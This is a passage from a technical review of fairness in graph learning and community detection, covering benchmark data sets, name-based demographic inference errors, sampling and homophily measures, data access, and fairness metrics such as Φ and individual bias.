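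Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested on a quarter of the players in the NBA data set, about 101 people. Roughly 40 of them have a positive label, and perhaps ten of those are from overseas. If the hit rate is 50% for both overseas and other players, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is about 18 percentage points.

Each Pokec sample has over 66,000 people, but most of them can't be used for testing, so the data set is less reliable than its size suggests. The group counts in the 2025 benchmark add up to 6,299 people for Pokec-n, presumably because few users stated their working field. If a quarter of them form the test set, the parity gap has a standard error of up to 2.7 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same test people removes part of this noise, because an unrepresentative test set affects both results.

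Most papers repeat training several times and report the standard deviation. If the test set stays the same, this reflects variation in training but not in who was chosen for the test set. It also leaves out the effect of every choice that the researchers made once and kept. The next table shows how much these omissions matter by comparing the parity gap of a plain GCN in four papers, all of which use region as the sensitive attribute on Pokec and age on Credit. The fourth paper is *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

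| Data set | Dai and Wang | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 4.8 ± 1.0 | 10.4 ± 1.5 | 8.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pokec-n | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 14.7 ± 0.4 | 2.8 ± 0.8 |
| Credit | – | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 4.3 | 11.9 ± 0.4 |

On Pokec-n, the same kind of model has a gap of 2.8 points in one paper and 14.7 in another, and both papers report a spread of less than one point. This difference between papers is larger than most improvements claimed for new methods. Readers can compare methods within a paper, but comparing a new method with a score copied from an earlier paper is unreliable.

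In results from 2026, the spread across runs differs widely between data sets. Zhu and colleagues' method, which aims for fairness without knowing anyone's group, had a parity gap of 0.86 ± 0.44 on Pokec-n, compared with 1.41 ± 0.60 for the best rival. On Credit its gap was 4.73 ± 4.63, so some runs were probably close to zero and others close to the plain GCN's 11.9. Its accuracy on Credit was 75.0%, the highest of the five methods compared but below the 77.9% from predicting "no default" for everyone.

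Pérez-Peralta and colleagues are more candid about noise than most. In one of their NBA experiments, a plain GCN had a parity gap of 11.3 ± 8.2 points and an equal opportunity gap of 19.1 ± 13.2. They write that the error bars prevent them from claiming state-of-the-art results. In their main NBA results, the plain GCN predicted a low salary for everyone and so had no gap. They also included methods that ignore ties, and one of these, which gives some training examples more weight, did as well as their best graph method. Averaged over five data sets, it had 70.3% accuracy and a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 70.2% and 6.0 points for the graph method.

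### Data sets in use in 2026

Papers still use the old data sets after the audit. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) describes Credit, both Pokec samples and NBA as "widely used real-world datasets". The same names recur in three papers from 2026: *FairGE* (January), *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (March) and *FairProp* (October). The table gives the sensitive attribute where a paper specifies it.

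| | German | Bail | Credit | Pokec | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairGE* | – | Used | Used | Region and gender, separately | – |
| *Mitigating topology biases* | Gender | – | – | Gender | Race |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | Age | – | – | Region | Nationality |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | Race | Age | Region | – |
| Oldenburg and colleagues | Gender | – | Age | Gender | Nationality |
| *FairProp* | Used | Race | Age | Gender | – |

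All six papers use Pokec, but region separates its users far more sharply than gender does. A method that handles one of these divisions may not handle the other, and *FairGE* is the only one of the six that tests both. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use a version of German that has the same clients as the original but different ties and a different sensitive attribute.

Of the new data, *FairGE* uses the smaller AMiner network, and Zhu and colleagues use Qian and colleagues' generator to make seven increasingly biased networks. They increase the bias by making the label depend more on the group. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of about zero on the least biased network and about 72 points on the most biased. Zhu and colleagues call the later networks more unfair, but much of the rise in the parity gap would appear even if a model classified everyone correctly. They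 also acknowledge that the constructed ties in Bail lack the structure of a social network, and give this as a reason why one version of their method did badly there.

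## Real network data sets and their minorities, 2022 to 2026

Networks with observed ties avoid the main fault of German, Bail and Credit, because their ties are actual friendships, follows or co-authorships. Their weak point is the group labels, because researchers often don't know who belongs to the minority and either guess or drop the people they can't classify.

Three surveys from 2022 list the available data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents 226 data sets used in 558 articles on fair machine learning from 2014 to mid-2021. More than 100 of them were used only once, while 118 articles used Adult, a table of US census records. German Credit, the source of the German network, was the third most used, with 35 articles. Fabris and colleagues point out that its records don't reliably show a client's sex, although many papers use sex as the sensitive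 attribute. Fairness results by gender on the German network therefore depend on labels that may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues list 39 network entries, giving the number of nodes and ties but not the sensitive attribute or group sizes. They list Bail and Recidivism separately, although the two are the same network.

### Eleven social networks

Most of the table below comes from Saxena and colleagues' list, because it gives the sensitive attribute and usually the group shares. The sizes of the Facebook, Google+ and Pokec data sets come from SNAP, Stanford University's public collection of networks. The two Dutch school entries follow two University of Oxford notes published with the data, *Description data set for 2010 tutorial* and *Information for the Dutch Social Behavior data of Chris Baerveldt*. The age split for Pokec comes from *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (Wagner,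 Singer and colleagues, 2017), and the face-to-face contacts come from *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022).

| Data set | Nodes | Ties | Minority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch school class | 26 | 63 or 221 | Boys, 35% | University of Oxford; Saxena and colleagues |
| Dutch Social Behavior, 19 schools | 990 | – | Pupils with a parent born abroad, about a third | University of Oxford |
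| SocioPatterns face-to-face contacts | 327 | 5,818 | Smaller gender, 44% | Karimi and Oliveira |
| Enron emails | 144 | 1,344 | Women, 24% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Norwegian company directors | 1,421 | 3,855 | Women, 37% | Saxena and colleagues |
| US political blogs | 1,222 | 19,089 | Left-leaning, 48% | Saxena and colleagues, share corrected |
| DBLP co-authors | 53,307 | 288,864 | Women, 19% | Saxena and colleagues |
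| GitHub followers | 89,630 | 167,359 | Women, 5.7% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | One gender, not identified | SNAP |
| Google+ | 107,614 | 13,673,453 | One gender, not identified | SNAP |
| Pokec, full network | 1,632,803 | 30,622,564 | Users over 31, 18.8% of those with a known age | SNAP; Wagner and colleagues |

Saxena and colleagues report 63 ties for the Dutch class of 26 pupils in their text, but 221 in their table. The original researchers surveyed the class four times, three months apart, and let each pupil name up to twelve good friends. Because nominations run one way, the network catalogue Netzschleuder has four directed networks under the name *dutch_school*, while a version for the programming language R, also called *dutch_school*, has undirected ones. The 221 could be the total for all four surveys, about 55 ties each. It could also be the number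 of nominations in one survey, if the 63 counts only pairs who named each other. A paper that uses this class needs to state which survey it took and how it turned nominations into ties.

Saxena and colleagues classify 52% of the political blogs as left-leaning, but the figure is 48% in two PageRank studies. The two sides differ by only about 50 blogs, so small differences in which blogs researchers keep can change which side is the minority.

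Each team extracts its own network from DBLP. Saxena and colleagues also list a version with 16,501 authors in data mining and databases, 26% of them women, and Karimi and Oliveira use one for 2010 with 170,984 authors, 21% of them women. Karimi and Oliveira's GitHub network has 311,755 people, more than three times as many as the one in the table. The Google+ network used in the fairness literature has 4,938 people, under 5% of the original release.

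### Gender and race guessed from names

Publication databases record authors' names but not their gender, so researchers usually infer it from first names. The usual tool looks up a name in a reference list. If 77% of the people called Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and mislabels about 23% of them.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, measured these errors by comparing the output of several tools with how 19,924 authors of articles in sociology, economics and communication described themselves in a survey. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of authors. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which works out at roughly 7% and 2%. Among Chinese authors, it was wrong for 43% of women and 13% of men. It misgendered 57% of transgender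 authors and, because it has only two labels, all non-binary authors.

It is hard to infer gender from Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet because much of the information is lost. Two names that a Chinese reader would recognise as a man's and a woman's can both become "Wei Zhang", and a larger reference list would not help tell them apart.

*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 leading finishers of seven marathons, whose organisers publish self-reported gender and nationality. The table counts an unclassified name as an error and shows the results without country information.

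| Tool | Women | Men | Asian nationalities | European nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.5% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Gender API | 12.3% | 5.0% | 18.6% | 2.4% |

All three tools met the team's standard of less than 10% error overall, although NamSor was about 35 times as likely to fail on an Asian runner as on a European one.

Error rates of 2% and 7% do more damage as the minority gets smaller. Among 1,000 programmers, 57 of them women, as on GitHub, the tool would label about 4 women as men and 18 men as women. A quarter of the 71 people labelled as women would then be men. If errors were independent between friends and everyone had the same number of ties, the measured correlation between friends' genders would fall by about a third. If 20% of the programmers were women, it would fall by about a sixth. Real errors aren't independent,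 because people with Chinese names often work with each other, and a tie between two misgendered women looks like a tie between two men.

Race is harder to guess. The best tool that Lockhart and colleagues tried was wrong for 14% of authors, even when partly correct answers counted as correct. It misclassified fewer than 10% of white authors but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African authors. If a tool recognises only 40% of a minority, the group will look much smaller than it is, and the tool will recognise both people in only about 16% of the group's internal ties.

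The errors also depend on social position. Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, studied a common method that predicts ethnicity from surnames and addresses. The method was most likely to misclassify members of minorities as white if they lived in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. If such people also have more ties, the data will leave out a minority's best-connected members, and a ranking will seem to treat the minority worse than it really does.

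Software that infers gender from photographs also makes errors, and earlier research cited by Lockhart and colleagues found it least accurate for dark-skinned women. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) recommends asking people their gender, but says this isn't feasible in large historical studies. Lockhart and colleagues suggest using the tools' probabilities in aggregate rather than assigning a label to each person. This works for estimating a group's size, but counting ties within the group requires more care. If two friends are each 50% likely to be women, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are. With homophily the true chance is higher, so the calculation would understate the number of ties between women.

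### People without a label, and labels with two values

A researcher can reduce wrong labels by accepting only confident guesses, but this leaves some people without a label. When Sebo and colleagues required 90% confidence from NamSor, its errors among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about 21% of runners no longer had a label. These losses fall unevenly across groups. In *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* (2015), a study of peer review, most of the people left without a gender had Asian names, mainly Chinese ones. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* (2022) left out everyone with an ambiguous name and adjusted its cut-offs so that errors were equally likely for men and women. This protects the comparison between men and women, but the people with ambiguous names are still excluded. For race, Kozlowski, Murray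 and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, found that confidence thresholds undercount Black authors and overcount white ones.

Removing a person from a network also removes a tie from each of their friends. Wagner and colleagues removed the 30% of Pokec users who gave no age. If those users had been typical, 49% of the friendships would have remained, but 67% did. The users without an age must therefore have had fewer friends on average, roughly half as many as the others if people formed friendships regardless of whether they gave an age. A test on the remaining network leaves out many of the users with few friends, whom algorithms based on ties already serve worst.

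Researchers also remove people who aren't connected to the main part of a network. In SNAP's *soc-pokec*, the largest part in which everyone can reach everyone else along directed ties has 80% of the users and 95% of the ties. To use an algorithm that needs such a network, researchers would have to remove 328,000 people, most of whom have few ties. If the minority has fewer ties on average, it will lose a larger share of its members.

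School survey data can also leave out pupils who miss one round of a survey. The Dutch Social Behavior data include only the 990 pupils who answered both surveys, a year apart, although 1,317 answered the second. Some of the difference comes from a school that joined late, but the data also exclude pupils who were absent, changed schools or refused, and the friendships their classmates reported with them.

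Most fairness metrics compare two groups, so researchers reduce attributes to two values. A Twitter network in Saxena and colleagues' list has 2,598 neutral users, 782 liberals and 180 conservatives. Conservatives are 5% of all users, but 19% if a researcher drops the neutral ones. In the Dutch schools, the foreign-born parents came mainly from Surinam, Morocco, Turkey and the Dutch Antilles. If a researcher groups all their children into one minority, a friendship between a Turkish and a Moroccan pupil counts as homophily.

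Taking minority labels from the network itself avoids these problems. Potka and colleagues used detected communities as their minority because groups such as hobby clubs may share no recorded trait. But detected communities have few ties to outsiders by design, so the data can't include a minority whose members mostly befriend the majority.

### Samples that change who looks popular

Even with perfect labels, a sample can misrepresent a minority's position. Wagner and colleagues tested four ways of drawing one:

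- Node sampling picks people at random and keeps the ties among them.
- Edge sampling picks ties at random and keeps the people they join, but no other ties.
- Snowball sampling starts with a random person and adds her friends and their friends, then starts again elsewhere if it needs more people.
- Random-walk sampling follows ties from person to person, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping to a random person.

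They grew networks of 10,000 people with a 20% minority, using the homophilic Barabási–Albert model with ten ties per newcomer. For each setting they made ten networks and drew ten samples of each size from every network. They compared the minority's share of the 100 people with the most ties in each sample to its share of the top 100 in the full network.

Samples were most accurate when people had no preference between groups. Errors were larger under heterophily than under homophily. At h = 0.25, where both groups prefer outsiders, the minority made up nearly 80% of the top 100 in the full network but only about 40% in a 10% node sample. Snowball samples also underrepresented the minority. Random-walk samples were the most accurate overall and stayed fairly accurate even when the groups were very unequal.

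The size of these errors is partly an artefact, because the top 100 is the top 1% of the full network but the top 10% of a sample of 1,000. Under Karimi and colleagues' growth equations, the minority holds about 85% of the top 1% at h = 0.25, but only about 50% of the top 10%, so even a perfectly faithful small sample would show a large drop. The rest of the error arises because a 10% node sample cuts people's average number of ties from 20 to about two, which leaves chance largely to decide who ranks high.

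A random walk visits people roughly in proportion to their number of ties, so it soon finds the hubs that make up the true top 100. For the same reason, it gives a poor estimate of group size. At h = 0.25 the minority has about 37% of all tie ends, so the walk will visit its members nearly twice as often as their 20% share of the population would suggest. Random walks suit studies of who is most popular, but a study that also needs the minority's share has to correct for the number of ties.

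Wagner and colleagues repeated the test on two real networks. On Pokec, with users over 31 as the minority, all four methods preserved the minority's visibility well. In the network of Brazilian sex workers and their clients, where every tie links the two groups, node sampling performed worst and edge sampling best.

### Single snapshots and unrecorded suggestions

Most of these data sets record a network at a single moment. A program collected the Pokec data from 25 to 27 May 2012, according to a copy on Hugging Face. Tests that use them in 2026 therefore reflect how Slovaks used one website 14 years earlier. A single snapshot also doesn't show which ties came first, so researchers can't tell whether popular users attracted friends from their own group or became popular because of those friends.

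A few releases cover several dates. Duke University's *Google+ Social Networks with Node Attributes* has four snapshots from 2011, over which the network grew from 4.7 million to 28.9 million users and from 10 to 16 links per user. But labels are scarce. The first snapshot has so few links between users and attributes that at least a fifth of users must list no attributes.

None of the platform data sets in the table records what the platform's algorithm suggested to users. Pokec's release, for example, contains only ties and profiles, so a same-group friendship that a user sought out looks the same as one she accepted from a list of suggestions. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need both the suggestions that users accepted and those they ignored.

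### Why assortativity misleads with unequal groups

The usual measure of homophily in such data is nominal assortativity,

r = (w − w₀)/(1 − w₀),

where w is the share of ties within groups and w₀ the share expected by chance, so the top line is the modularity used to score friend recommendations. The value is 0 under random mixing and 1 when no tie crosses between groups.

Karimi and Oliveira show that r shrinks as the minority gets smaller, even when preferences stay the same. In their test networks, two people form a tie with a probability proportional to h if they belong to the same group and to 1 − h if they don't. The table gives the results of their formula for h = 0.8.

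| Minority share | Minority members' ties that stay in the group | Majority members' ties that go to the minority | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 17% | 1% | 0.16 |

With two groups, r is the first percentage minus the second. A member of a 5% minority who strongly prefers her own group still has few members to choose from, so most of her friends are outsiders and r is low. The measure correctly describes how well one friend's group predicts the other's, but it is misleading when a researcher uses it to measure the strength of people's preferences or to compare networks whose minorities differ in size.

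Their adjusted version divides the share of ties between groups i and j by f_i·f_j, the product of the groups' population shares, and then calculates r as before. The divided shares must first be rescaled to add up to 1, a step missing from the printed formula. The adjusted value is 0.60 in every row of the table.

The correction changes the reading of real data. On GitHub, the adjusted value is 0.15, whereas r is 0.04, which would suggest that gender hardly matters. In DBLP, the adjusted value stayed between 0.14 and 0.16 from 1980 to 2010, while the share of women rose from 11% to 21%. Over the same period, r rose from 0.06 to 0.10, which would suggest that computer scientists had become more homophilic. Two column headings in the published tie counts appear to be swapped, because the counts give the reported r for GitHub only if 149,069 ties are between men and women and 1,381,069 are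 among men.

Karimi and Oliveira also estimate h separately for each group, as Karimi and colleagues had done for their growth model. Their GitHub counts give about 0.66 for women and 0.50 for men, which suggests that only women prefer their own gender. However, the method assumes that both groups are equally active. In a network where nobody has any preference but members of a 20% minority have twice as many ties as majority members, the formulas give 0.89 for the minority and 0.22 for the majority, so a difference in activity looks like strong opposing preferences.

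### An estimator that allows for activity

Sajjadi and colleagues designed a measure that removes both group size and activity. They start from the number of tie ends in each group and count how many ways there are to join them up for each possible number of cross-group ties. They then give every within-group tie a weight h and every cross-group tie a weight 1 − h, and look for the h that makes the observed network most likely. A close approximation needs no search:

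h = 1/(1 + e_ab/√(e_aa·e_bb)),

where e_ab is the number of ties between the groups, and e_aa and e_bb are twice the numbers within them.

The formula works because size and activity cancel out. If a group becomes more active, its internal ties grow with the square of its activity and its cross-group ties grow proportionally, so the ratio in the formula stays the same. In the example with the more active minority, the formula gives the correct value of h, exactly 0.5. For GitHub, h is 0.58.

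Sajjadi and colleagues tested the method on synthetic networks with known h. It recovered the right value for different group sizes and activity levels, and preferential attachment did not affect its accuracy. Triadic closure caused errors of up to 0.3 in strongly heterophilic networks but only small errors in homophilic ones. The method also gives confidence intervals, which assortativity lacks.

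For directed networks they offer separate estimates for the two groups, but the printed formula seems to invert the ratio of group sizes. If N stands for group size, the formula would give a 20% minority with no preference an h of about 0.06 instead of 0.5.

On real data, the method's results agreed with ordinary assortativity in high schools, where the sexes are balanced. In physics and computer science, they showed a small preference for co-authors of the same gender, which declined over time. Karimi and Oliveira's DBLP counts only partly support the decline, since the formula above gives 0.58 for 1980, 1990 and 2000, and 0.57 for 2010.

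Sajjadi and colleagues overstate the result by calling it "choice homophily". If women are more common in some subfields than in others, and people write papers within their subfield, h will exceed 0.5 even if nobody considers gender.

Pokec shows why activity matters in practice. Wagner and colleagues report that 92% of its ties join users of the same age group, against 81.3% expected by chance. Group sizes alone would give an expected share of 69.5%, but 81.3% makes sense if users over 31 have about half as many friends as younger ones. In that case h is about 0.85, which is strong homophily, although Wagner and colleagues call it moderate.

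### Consent, privacy and access

The Facebook data came from survey participants who used an app, according to a description on Academic Torrents. The release also covers the participants' friends, who may not have consented. To protect them, the publishers replaced the meaning of each profile feature with a code. A researcher can see that two people have the same gender but not which gender it is. This is enough to compute metrics that compare ties within and between groups, such as dyadic parity, but not to find out whether an algorithm disadvantages women.

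Pokec's release is also anonymised, but it covers a whole national network and includes each user's age, gender and hobbies. Users had no chance to refuse because the program read their profiles directly from the website. Copies still circulate on other sites, so users who have deleted their profiles can't withdraw them from research.

Large data sets of this kind have become harder to collect. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. In the European Union, however, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they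 can keep the data secure. Their research must concern systemic risks in the Union, which include threats to the right to non-discrimination.

Researchers could in principle use this route to request records of which accounts a platform suggested to whom, which open data sets lack. But it doesn't replace open benchmarks, because a platform grants access for one approved project, and another team that wants to check the result has to apply for the same data. The route also doesn't cover a national network the size of Pokec, which falls below the threshold.

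*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) avoids the privacy problem by publishing only totals for whole communities of researchers. It draws on OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and infers gender and origin from authors' names. The indicators can show how the make-up of a field changes, but testing a ranking or recommendation algorithm requires labels for individual people.

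## Measures of whether small communities are found, 2019 to 2026

In some fairness tests for community detection, researchers group people by gender, race or another sensitive attribute and check how each group is represented in the communities. In others, they treat the true communities as the groups and check whether a method finds small ones as well as it finds large ones. The second approach needs no sensitive attributes, so it avoids the problem of guessed labels, but researchers learn less from it about social minorities.

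### Scores that hide a missed community

Researchers score a method by comparing its clusters with known communities, such as university departments or groups planted in a synthetic network. Suppose a network has one community of 90 people and one of 10. Method A wrongly puts 8 members of the small community in the large cluster, while Method B wrongly puts 8 members of the large community in the small cluster.

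| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster sizes | 98 and 2 | 82 and 18 |
| People placed correctly | 92% | 92% |
| Rand index | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adjusted Rand index (ARI) | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Normalized mutual information (NMI) | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Large community placed correctly | 100% | 91% |
| Small community placed correctly | 20% | 100% |

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of people that a method correctly puts together or keeps apart. Both methods have the same Rand index and the same share of people placed correctly, although method A misplaces most of the small community. Ninety of the 100 people belong to the large community, so their results dominate any average over people.

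The other two scores do separate the methods. ARI corrects the Rand index for agreement that would arise by chance. NMI measures how much a person's cluster reveals about her true community, as

NMI = MI/√(H(C)·H(P)),

where MI is the mutual information between the true communities C and the clusters P, and H is the entropy of their sizes.

These scores can mislead too, however, when there are more communities. Suppose there are ten copies of the network, and a method merges each community of 10 with the community of 90 in the same copy. The method finds none of the ten small communities, yet its NMI is 0.94 and its ARI is 0.89.

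Mergers like this are a known weakness of methods that maximize modularity, such as Louvain and its successor Leiden. Merging two groups raises modularity if they share more ties than expected by chance, and small groups in a large network are expected to share very few. In a network of 10,000 ties, two groups with 100 tie ends each would be expected to share 100 × 100/20,000 = 0.5 ties, so merging them raises modularity even if they share only one. *Measuring group fairness in community detection* (de Vink, Takes and Saxena, 2025) lists this "resolution limit" among the problems of modularity.

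### People left out of the main communities

Mehrabi, Peng and colleagues (2019) found in *Debiasing Community Detection* that common methods leave many weakly connected people out of the largest communities, which are usually the only ones analysts study. They tested Louvain, which uses only ties, and CESNA, which also uses people's attributes, on two data sets. One covered 7,320 Twitter users in the Gamergate controversy, whom crowd workers had labelled as supporters, opponents or unaffiliated. The other covered 10,074 users discussing the 2016 US election.

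Louvain left 21% of the Gamergate users and 20% of the election users without a community or in an insignificant one. CESNA left 69% and 95%, respectively. Studying only the main communities that Louvain found would have missed 40% of the unique hashtags in the Gamergate data and 13% in the election data.

The team's remedy, CLAN, first runs Louvain, then trains a classifier on the text of people in the large communities and uses it to move everyone else into one of them. This left nobody out and raised the F1 score from 0.43 to 0.48 on Gamergate and from 0.75 to 0.79 on the election.

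Saxena and colleagues object that a method could instead help weakly connected people by identifying small communities correctly, so that later analyses could give those communities equal weight. De Vink and colleagues add that CLAN may dissolve real minority communities. Tests on the two data sets were unlikely to show such harm, because each had two main camps and no known small community. A phone network that includes a village of 30 people would be a harder test.

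### Two definitions from 2022

Saxena and colleagues proposed two definitions of fairness for community detection. The first requires that two members of the same true community have the same chance of ending up in the same cluster, whichever community it is:

P(u and v together | both in C_i) = P(u and v together | both in C_j) for all i and j.

Method A keeps together all the pairs in the large community but only 29 of the 45 pairs (64%) in the small one, so it fails.

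The definition covers only pairs of people who belong together and does not penalize joining people who belong apart, so a method that puts the whole network in one cluster satisfies it. Saxena and colleagues point this out and advise also checking the quality of the clusters. But checking with NMI may not be enough, since the method that merged all ten small communities also satisfies the definition and has an NMI of 0.94.

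The second definition first matches clusters to true communities. It then requires the same share of correctly placed members in each,

|C′_i ∩ C_i|/|C_i| = |C′_j ∩ C_j|/|C_j|,

where C′_i is the cluster matched to community C_i. A community without a matching cluster gets zero. The single all-inclusive cluster now fails, with 100% for the large community and 0% for the small one. A method that places only 30% of each community correctly would still pass.

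### Φ, a measure based on slope

De Vink and Saxena (2024), in *Group Fairness Metrics for Community Detection Methods in Social Networks*, turned the idea of equal detection into a score, Φ. It takes four steps:

1. Match each true community with a cluster, starting with the pair that overlaps most. Each cluster can be used once, and communities left over score zero.
2. Score each community in one of three ways: the fraction of its members in the matched cluster (FCCN), the fraction of its internal ties preserved there (FCCE), or F1 = 2|c ∩ p|/(|c| + |p|), where c is the community and p the cluster. F1 also penalizes outsiders in the cluster.
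3. Plot the scores against a property of the communities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line.
4. Calculate Φ = (2/π)·arctan(slope).

The property can be size, density (the share of possible internal ties that exist) or conductance (the share of a community's ties that lead outside). A Φ of zero counts as fair. When the property is size, a positive Φ means the method finds large communities better than small ones.

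For method A, Φ by size is 0.43 with FCCN and 0.36 with F1. For method B, Φ is −0.06 with FCCN but +0.15 with F1, because 8 of the 18 people in the small community's cluster are outsiders. Whether method B favours the small or the large community therefore depends on the score. De Vink and colleagues recommend F1 if a researcher uses only one score.

Φ has several limitations. It is zero if a method finds every community equally badly, as de Vink and colleagues acknowledge. The line can also be flat if a method misses only the medium-sized communities. With two communities, Φ cannot exceed 0.5, even if the method finds all of the large one and none of the small one. Rescaling community sizes also makes Φ hard to compare between networks, since ranges of 5 to 13 members and 1 to 107 members both become 0 to 1.

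### The LFR and ABCD generators

To know the true communities, researchers usually plant them. The two standard generators are LFR, named after Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi, and ABCD, the Artificial Benchmark for Community Detection. Unlike growth models with labelled groups, they fix the communities before adding any ties. In outline, both work as follows:

1. Draw each node's number of ties from a power law, so that a few nodes have many.
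2. Draw the community sizes from another power law and assign the nodes to communities.
3. Place most ties inside communities and the rest elsewhere, in proportions set by a mixing parameter.

In LFR, the mixing parameter μ is the fraction of ties that cross between communities, so at μ = 1 no ties are internal. In ABCD, the parameter ξ is the fraction of ties placed at random across the whole network, some of which land inside a community by chance. At ξ = 1 the whole network is random. ABCD is also about 100 times faster than LFR.

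The difference between μ and ξ matters when one community is very large. In the network with communities of 90 and 10 people, if everyone has the same number of ties, only 18% of random ties would cross between communities. Setting μ to 0.4 would therefore give people fewer ties within their own community than chance would, which no value of ξ can do. With hundreds of small communities, the two parameters are almost equal, and de Vink and colleagues matched μ = 0.6 with ξ = 0.603.

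### Which methods did well

The preprint of the 2025 paper *Quantifying Group Fairness in Community Detection* reports tests of 24 methods. The tests used LFR, ABCD and HICH-BA, a growth model with homophily and triadic closure, as well as three real networks: books on US politics, American college football teams, and emails at a European research centre. The table lists methods that the preprint describes as both accurate and fair by community size.

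| Networks | Communities | Community sizes | Accurate and fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR, μ = 0.2 | About 280 | 20–98 | Infomap, Walktrap, Significance, RSC-K, RSC-V |
| LFR, μ = 0.6 | About 280 | 20–98 | None |
| ABCD, ξ = 0.2 | About 270 | 20–115 | Infomap, Walktrap, Significance, RSC-SSE |
| HICH-BA, one dominant community | 10 | 42–8,965 | SBM, SBM-Nested |
| Real networks | 3, 12 and 42 | 1–107 | Significance |

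Infomap and Walktrap use random walks, which tend to stay inside a community. Significance searches for clusters so dense that they are unlikely to occur by chance, and the SBM methods fit a statistical model of how groups connect. The three RSC methods have an advantage because the researcher supplies the number of communities.

Most methods favoured large communities on LFR networks, and the bias grew as the communities became more mixed. At μ = 0.6, the methods with a fair score had very low NMI, so they failed on communities of every size. On the real networks, every method except one favoured large communities. One department in the email network has a single member, and no method based on ties could recognize that person as a community.

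Community size was one source of bias. Most methods were also better at finding communities with few outside ties, and Louvain, Leiden and similar methods favoured sparse communities on ABCD networks.

De Vink and colleagues recommend Significance and Infomap for general use but, judging by their own HICH-BA results, neither suits a network with a majority and minorities. Significance returned more than 3,000 clusters where there were nine or ten communities, and Infomap also found far too many. This weakness couldn't be seen on the LFR and ABCD networks because their largest communities hold only about 1% of the nodes. When one community held about 90%, only seven of the 24 methods had an NMI above 0.4. On this evidence the SBM methods are the better choice for such a network.

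### A score for each person

Corriera, Takes and Saxena (2026), in *Individual Fairness in Community Detection*, score people instead of communities. For each person they compare the list of people in her true community with the list in her cluster, using the cosine distance between them. If the community has a members, the cluster b, and the two share c, her individual bias is

1 − c/√(ab).

In method A, the eight people absorbed by the large cluster score 0.74, the two left behind score 0.55, and everyone in the large community scores 0.04.

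The score for the whole network is the standard deviation of these values and can range from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.20 for method A and 0.21 for method B. The methods look about equally unfair because each treats eight people much worse than most others, and the measure ignores which community those people come from. Corriera and colleagues likewise found that individual bias can be high even when group fairness or accuracy is good.

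Like Φ, this score can improve when a method gets worse. In tests of 30 methods on ABCD networks, Walktrap's score improved from 0.31 at ξ = 0.4 to 0.06 at ξ = 0.6, where communities are harder to find. This is most likely because Walktrap did badly on almost all communities at ξ = 0.6.

The results also depend heavily on the generator's settings. Significance was among the fairest methods on de Vink and colleagues' ABCD networks at ξ = 0.2. On Corriera and colleagues' networks with the same ξ, it scored 0.39, while Leiden and Combo scored zero. The planted communities in these networks had 100 to 1,000 members, compared with 20 to about 115 in de Vink and colleagues' networks. Significance tends to break up large or sparse communities, which probably explains why it did worse on Corriera and colleagues' networks.

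### Planted communities and social minorities

A planted community is a set of nodes with extra ties among themselves, and its members don't have to share a gender, race or anything else. A social minority may have no community of its own. For example, if the communities are research fields and women make up 20% of each, a method could find every community perfectly without revealing anything about women as a group.

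A method with a Φ of zero could also serve women worse than men. If women have fewer ties than men in every field, the method may misplace them more often in both large and small communities. A researcher with gender labels could check this by averaging the individual bias scores of women and men separately.

### Balance within communities

In another line of research, communities are considered fair when they mix social groups. *Modularity-Based Fairness in Network Communities*, a master's thesis from the University of Ioannina, calls this balance-fairness. A common version compares a group's share of each community with its share of the whole network.

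This aim can conflict with accurate detection. Suppose the community of 10 is an ethnic minority and the community of 90 is the majority. A method that finds both exactly gets the worst possible balance, since the minority's share is 0% in one cluster and 100% in the other, against 10% overall. Putting everyone in one cluster gives perfect balance but fails to identify the minority. De Vink and colleagues object that forced balance ignores how people connect and suits fair clustering better than community detection. Balance makes sense for dividing pupils into project teams, but not for finding an isolated group that a health service has failed to reach.

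Gkartzios, Pitoura and Tsaparas use group modularity, which measures whether each social group is equally well connected inside each community. Balance alone would not detect a minority that has its proportional share of a cluster but few ties there. Corriera and colleagues report that versions of Louvain that optimize group modularity were fairer, but often had lower ordinary modularity and produced more communities. In another paper, Gkartzios and colleagues (2025) separate the ties within groups from those between groups, so that an algorithm can optimize either.

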